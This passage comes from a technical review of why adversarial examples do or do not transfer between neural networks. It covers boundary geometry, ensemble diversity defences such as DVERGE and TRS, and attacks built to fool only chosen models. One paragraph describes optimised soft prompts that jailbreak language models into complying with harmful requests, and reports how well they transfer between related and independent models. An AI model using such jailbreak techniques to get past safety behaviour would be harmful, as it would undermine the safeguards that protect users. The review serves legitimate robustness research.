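The result is weaker evidence about the distance between decision boundaries. Suppose two linear models have normals at an angle $\theta$, and the input is at distance $m$ from the first boundary. An attacker can move the input parallel to the second boundary, which leaves the second model's score unchanged, and fool the first model with a perturbation of length $m/\sin\theta$. The shortest perturbation that reaches the first boundary has length $m$, so this one is 1.8 times the minimum at 33 degrees, the estimate for undefended models on MNIST, and 5.8 times the minimum at 10 degrees.

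Nakkiran's l2 budget of 2.5 was large enough that the experiment could have succeeded even on networks whose boundaries nearly coincide. The budget is about 23 times the median boundary distance of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, which was about 0.11. In the flat-boundary approximation, an angle of only 2.5 degrees between the boundaries would leave room for an attack that doesn't transfer. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and because reaching a chosen label usually takes a longer step than reaching any wrong one.

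The construction assumes an attacker who wants the attack to fail on other models and can train ten of them. All the networks had the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether including ten ResNets in the loss would also keep a transformer on the correct label. Keeping the ten ResNets on the correct label also kept a new ResNet there, so they must have shared most of their relevant sensitivity with it.

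### Weights that training never changes

Random starting weights can produce attacks that belong to one network. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* studies networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x),$$

in which each output weight $u_i$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and only the hidden weights $w_i$ are trained. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, but all the training data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of these dimensions unused.

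Training never moves the part of $w_i$ in the unused dimensions, written $\hat w_i$, from its random starting value, and this makes the network sensitive there. With high probability, the part of its gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units active at the input. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is 0.35 for a network of any width.

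The paper also gives an explicit perturbation that changes the label. For an input $x_0$ that the network labels $y_0$, it is

$$-\,y_0\,\alpha \sum_{i} \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\hat w_i ,$$

with α large enough to outweigh the score. It lowers the input to units that support the current label and raises the input to those that oppose it. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input in the subspace.

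This second theorem applies only when ℓ is at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$. With 784 dimensions, the network can therefore have at most three hidden units, even if the data span only one dimension. With the 150,000 or so dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, it can have about 200. The bound on the gradient doesn't have this restriction, but a large gradient alone doesn't prove that a short attack exists.

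The paper proves nothing about transfer. But because training never changes the off-data weights, we can infer that two networks with independent starting weights have unrelated gradients in the unused dimensions, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt\ell$, or about 0.05 for 392 unused dimensions. A perturbation that moves the first network's score by 1 would then move the second's by around 0.05, and would be equally likely to move it towards or away from its boundary. The sum of the two networks' perturbations would move both scores by about 1, but would be about 1.41 times as long as either perturbation alone, as in the XOR example.

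If two networks instead started from the same weights, they would share the perturbation's direction exactly, even after training on different data from the same subspace. In this setting, the starting weights, not the data, determine whether attacks that move inputs off that subspace transfer.

The argument assumes that the data lie exactly in a subspace and that training puts no penalty on the weights. Real images only approximate the first condition. The first 86 principal components of MNIST contain 90% of its variance and the first 153 contain 95%, so training would still slightly change the weights in the remaining directions. One experiment suggests that sensitivity to attacks within the data subspace is separate from sensitivity to attacks perpendicular to it. It used three-layer networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, with starting weights of different sizes in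 the first layer. With smaller starting weights, perpendicular attacks had to be longer, but attacks within the subspace hardly changed. Attacks within the subspace exploit weights that the network learned from the data, so they have a better chance of fooling a second network trained on the same images.

### One function with two sets of features

An attack on one network can fail on another that gives identical answers to every input, if the attacker changes something other than the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start from a network $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ computes $H$ internal features. They build a second network by multiplying the features by $Q^{-1}$ and replacing the weights with $\tilde w = Q^\top w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The changes cancel, so both networks compute the same function and have the same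 decision boundaries, and every attack on the input transfers between them.

Suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the features. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $\tilde w\cdot\delta$. The networks then act as two linear classifiers with different weights, and the cosine between $w$ and $\tilde w$ determines how much of the attack transfers. If $Q$ is a random rotation, that cosine has mean zero and variance $1/H$. With 512 features, its absolute value averages 0.035 and has a less than 0.01% chance of exceeding 0.2. In Gupta and colleagues' formulas, the expected size of the harm to the second network falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt H$, and only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of features, although they describe the harm itself as falling exponentially.

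They tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed, each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make networks assign them to another class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Hidden-layer perturbations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on new ones. Attacks on the earliest layer they tried transferred best, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much. Attacking up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer.

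The l-infinity budgets ran from 0.25 to 1. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest would allow changes of up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, eight times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. The pixel attacks may therefore have succeeded partly because they heavily damaged the images.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They optimised a soft prompt, a string of 80 artificial word vectors placed before the user's message, to make a model comply with harmful requests. Soft prompts computed on one model rarely worked on an independently developed model with vectors of the same length, although attacks written as ordinary text had transferred in earlier work. Gupta and colleagues list as a limit on this evidence that soft prompts often varied in strength between runs, even on the model they were computed on.

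Soft prompts did transfer consistently between models with a common origin. These were 13 closely related models, saved at different points while fine-tuning one Llama 3 model on three datasets. The average cosine between the internal features of any two of them was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment, another similarity measure, was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. The cosine is the better guide here because centred kernel alignment ignores rotations of the features, so it would give a perfect score to the two networks in the proof, between which feature attacks almost never transfer.

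The counterexample assumes that the two networks differ by a random rotation, and Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks differ in more ways. It also assumes that the attacker can change a network's internal features directly, rather than only submit inputs. It therefore leaves open whether accurate models share adversarial inputs.

Gupta and colleagues nevertheless use the idea to explain why other researchers failed to transfer image attacks between vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In many of these models, an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. Gupta and colleagues argue that images act like changes to internal features, while text acts as the shared input. But an image is an input, and their own proof implies that models computing the same function of images would share every image attack.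 The attacks must therefore fail because the models respond to images differently. Their measurements point to the adapter, since no two models had similar features for the same images just after it. When they optimised that intermediate representation against the language model alone, the attacks transferred to other models.

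## Training models on real data so that attacks do not transfer

The XOR artifact shows that accurate models can fail to share attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues had to add it to the images. They asked whether the same can happen on any real dataset. The best evidence comes from defences in which researchers train several networks, average their outputs as an ensemble, and aim to give each network different weaknesses. If this works on ordinary photographs, then accurate models that rarely share attacks are possible on real data.

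Low transfer between the members of an ensemble is good evidence that their adversarial directions differ, but only if each member is still accurate and easy to fool. Members that have become robust resist attacks from any source, so attacks can transfer poorly between them even when they share adversarial directions.

### Pushing the gradients apart

The most direct method penalises networks whose loss gradients point the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* trains $N$ networks on

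$$\frac1N\sum_{i} J_i \;+\; \lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big).$$

The first term is the members' average loss. The second, the gradient alignment loss, is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, and λ sets its weight. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small signal even when their input is negative, because ordinary ReLU units put so many zeros in the gradients that training stalls.

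The penalty is smallest when every pair of gradients has a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.25 for five networks. If the gradients also have equal length, they cancel out, and an attack on the average loss stalls, as with the randomised ensembles. This can make ensembles trained this way look more robust than they are.

The paper tested five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, using attacks computed on a separately trained ensemble with an l-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Under the most damaging of five attacks, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.09, the diverse ensemble's accuracy under attack was only 11.7%.

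These figures are for attacks from outside the ensemble. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained three ResNet-20 networks with the same penalty and measured how often attacks transferred between them. For two of the three, more than 80% of successful attacks on one also fooled the other. Penalising the cosine at the training images had not stopped the networks from sharing weaknesses.

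### Training each network on the others' weaknesses

Yang and colleagues' own method works with perturbed images instead of gradient angles. Take two training images, say a dog and a ship. The method changes the ship by at most ε per colour value until a hidden layer of network $j$ responds to it almost as it does to the dog. The result $x'_j$ still looks like a ship, but network $j$ tends to call it a dog. Every other network $i$ then trains to call it a ship, by minimising

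$$\sum_{j\neq i} J_i(x'_j,\, y_{\text{ship}})$$

averaged over random pairs of images and a randomly chosen layer. All the networks take turns, so each one's weaknesses keep changing as the others learn. In ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, one network learns to resist attacks from fixed ones.

Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, and only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. They computed these attacks with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, on images that all three networks classified correctly. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP, an earlier method that trains the networks to differ in the scores they give to wrong classes.

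The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three-member ensembles. Transferred attacks come from separate ordinary ensembles, and an image counts as correct only if the ensemble withstands all 30 attacks on it.

| Training | Clean images | Transferred attacks, budget 0.03 | White-box attack, budget 0.01 | White-box attack, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
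| Gradient alignment loss | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |

The DVERGE ensemble is the best evidence here that a real dataset allows low transfer between accurate models. It lost less than three points of clean accuracy, and attacks on its members rarely transferred. But a white-box attack on the whole ensemble at the same budget of 0.03 reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. Almost every image therefore has a perturbation that defeats the three networks together, as in the XOR example.

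Part of the low transfer between members may come from their robustness, because each member trains on images with perturbations of up to 0.07. When Yang and colleagues took the perturbed images only from early layers, the individual members became noticeably harder to fool directly. Raising the perturbation limit in training from 0.03 to 0.07 cut transfer between members from 8–10% to 3–6%. It had a much larger effect on the ensemble's accuracy against outside attacks, which rose from 4.2% to 53.2%.

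Adversarial examples still transferred between some pairs of networks. In a five-member ensemble trained at 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples from one member fooled another, and 48% transferred the other way. Yang and colleagues do not explain why. CIFAR-10 may contain too few distinct patterns for five networks to rely on different ones, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

An attacker who trains their own DVERGE ensemble also does much better than one who uses ordinary networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, switching from ordinary networks to a DVERGE ensemble lowered the defender's accuracy from 51.0% to 23.8% for three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles therefore appear to share many weaknesses, even when the networks inside each one do not.

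### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A gradient describes the loss only close to one image. Two boundaries can follow the same diagonal line in tiny steps, like staircases, with the flat parts of one beside the upright parts of the other. Their normals are perpendicular almost everywhere, but the boundaries are never more than about a step apart, so an attack that goes a little past one also crosses the other. *TRS* (2021) uses a similar picture to argue that diverse gradients must be combined with smooth models. The same effect could help explain how ImageNet networks with nearly perpendicular gradients can have closely matching decision regions.

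A model is β-smooth if moving an input by a distance $r$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta r$. If the gradient has length 1 and β is 0.1, a step of length 1 can turn the gradient by at most about 6 degrees. Two smooth models with perpendicular gradients at an image therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients where the attack ends. If β is large, the angle between their gradients at the image gives almost no information about the angle a short distance away.

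*TRS* turns this into bounds on the probability that both models classify an input correctly and an attack of l2 size at most ε on model $F$ then fools both $F$ and $G$. For untargeted attacks, the upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $B$ is the largest gradient length, $S_{\max}$ is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for any wrong label. The bound applies only when its denominator is positive, which limits it to small perturbation budgets.

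The square root equals $\cos(\theta/2)$ for gradients at an angle θ, the same factor that determines the size of the smallest perturbation that fools two linear models at once. This factor appears because no perturbation can make an angle smaller than θ/2 with both gradients. The proof uses only this fact about the perturbation, so the bound also covers attacks that target both models together.

Perpendicular gradients therefore lower the bound only slightly. Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 2, $B$ and β are 1, and ε is 0.5. The bound is 26.7% for parallel gradients and 22.3% for perpendicular ones. Halving the maximum length of the parallel gradients lowers their bound to 16%.

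The conditions are also hard to meet. If a ten-class model misclassifies even one input in the data distribution, it gives some wrong label a probability of at least 1/10, so $\ell_{\min}$ is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, under the usual cross-entropy loss. A single input with parallel gradients sets $S_{\max}$ to 1. As printed, the targeted version of the bound takes $\ell_{\min}$ over every input, including images that belong to the target class. An accurate model's loss on those images is close to zero, so the bound would never apply to it. Excluding those images would avoid the problem.

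The lower bound for untargeted attacks is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} ,$$

where α is the largest share of inputs on which the attack may fail against $F$, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the error rates on clean data, and $S_{\min}$ is the smallest cosine between the gradients. The number $c_F$ is the least progress along the gradient that fools $F$ at any input, and $c_G$ is the most that $G$ requires at any input. Both include an allowance for curvature, which widens the gap between them when β is large.

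*TRS* reads this as a guarantee that grows as the gradients become more similar. But for error-free models with parallel gradients and an attack that never fails on $F$, the bound reduces to

$$\frac{c_F - c_G}{\varepsilon - c_G},$$

which is positive only if $G$ is easier to fool at its hardest input than $F$ is at its easiest. If $F$ and $G$ are the same model, every successful attack transfers, but the bound is zero or negative. It therefore explains little of the transfer that experiments find between similar networks.

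### Adding smoothness to the training

*TRS* adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x\ell_F,\nabla_x\ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\Big).$$

The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the best outcome, whereas minimising a plain cosine would favour gradients that point in opposite directions. The second term penalises long gradients anywhere within δ of the image. It limits $B$ directly and β only indirectly, on the assumption that networks with short gradients also tend to have gradients that change slowly.

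On CIFAR-10, ensembles of ResNet-20 networks trained this way were 86.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble. Of the ensembles *TRS* compared, only its own and DVERGE had low transfer between members. The next table shows how much each penalty contributes to accuracy under white-box attack, in percent.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, single-step attack, budget 0.04 | CIFAR-10, PGD, budget 0.02 | MNIST, PGD, budget 0.15 |
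|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness only | 9.3 | 13.8 | 80.7 |
| Both | 24.9 | 15.1 | 85.1 |

The ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients withstood a third of single-step attacks but no PGD attacks at half the budget, which suggests that its gradients misled the weaker attack. Smoothness alone gave nearly all of the robustness to PGD, and the similarity penalty added 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on MNIST. The penalty helped more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1%. The PGD results agree with the upper bound, in which shorter gradients matter more than larger angles. Smoothness also makes the low transfer weaker evidence about adversarial directions, because shorter gradients move each network's boundary further from the images.

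### Stronger attacks and larger budgets

The measured robustness of these ensembles depends heavily on the attack and the budget. *TRS* repeated the white-box tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 PGD steps instead of 50. At a budget of 0.01, ADP's accuracy fell from 9.0% to 2.9%, and the ensemble trained with the gradient alignment loss kept 7.8%. DVERGE kept 35.7% and the TRS ensemble 50.2%, both close to their 50-step figures. At a budget of 0.02, DVERGE kept 8.8% and the TRS ensemble 14.5%. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but *DVERGE* also reported that more steps barely reduced its ensemble's accuracy.

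Adversarial training protects against white-box attacks much better than diversity training does, and combining the two adds little to that protection. *TRS* measured accuracy under PGD on the images that each ensemble classified correctly before the attack. At a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 76.1%, and adding the TRS penalty gave 76.6%. In three-member ensembles, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4% but lowered white-box accuracy at 0.03 from 48.2% to 44.1%. Robust ImageNet classifiers tend to be sensitive to the same parts of an image, so making ensemble members robust may conflict with making them different.

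Later work has kept the smoothness requirement and moved closer to adversarial training. *LOTOS* (2024) describes TRS as outperforming earlier methods. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists two newer approaches, one that trains against attacks from many public models and another that saves time by using weaker attacks while diversifying the networks' internal representations.

### Examples that fool only chosen models

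An attacker can also reduce transfer without changing any network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, choose a set of networks to fool and a set to protect, and maximise

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attacked}}\lambda_i L(f_i, x, y) \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{protected}}\lambda_j L(f_j, x, y),$$

where $L$ is large when a network's score for the correct label is low compared with the others. Nakkiran's attack uses a similar objective, but he tested only networks of one architecture. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, three quite different convolutional networks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when they fooled one network and protected the other two, with the success of an ordinary attack in brackets.

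| Dataset | Attacked network | Success on the attacked network | Success on the protected networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 98.4% (99.6%) | VGG-16 1.1% (74.8%), DenseNet-121 1.6% (79.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94.0% (98.0%) | ResNet-50 0.2% (43.2%), DenseNet-121 0.1% (46.1%) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 99.3% (99.9%) | VGG-16 0.7% (50.3%), DenseNet-121 0.2% (51.3%) |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 98.9% (99.7%) | ResNet-50 0.2% (37.9%), DenseNet-121 0.1% (39.2%) |

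Nearly every image therefore has a perturbation that fools one network while the other two stay correct. The three networks also share many adversarial examples, since ordinary attacks transferred between them 38% to 80% of the time. Whether an attack transfers depends partly on which part of the source's adversarial region it reaches. An ordinary attack follows the source's loss and often reaches a part that also fools other networks, while the reversed terms steer the search to a part that fools only the source.

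These private regions can be small, and, as with Nakkiran's attack, they can exist even when the decision boundaries lie close together. An attack that has full access to every network and searches for these regions can find them even if an ordinary attack would rarely reach them.

An attacker without the networks' weights can train copies with the same algorithms and settings, then attack the copies. In this setting, the lowest success rate on protected networks that Wang and colleagues report is 5.26%, compared with 0.04% when the attacker has the weights. The method relies on systematic differences between networks, such as those due to architecture. It works poorly when the attacked and protected networks come from the same training procedure, because copies cannot reproduce the differences that arise by chance between two runs.

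Wang and colleagues also found that a perturbation alone can be used to predict which networks it will fool. They generated attacks on one network, recorded which of two other networks each attack fooled, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the result (both, neither, or only one or the other) from the perturbation without the image. The four outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the classifier was right on about 75% to 79% of new perturbations. Separate classifiers for each image class reached 91% to 92%. Shared and private perturbations thus have recognisable patterns that recur across images, although a perturbation can also reveal something about the image it came from. By attacking this classifier, they could target one network and spare another using only the networks' outputs, with attack success on the protected network as low as 12%.
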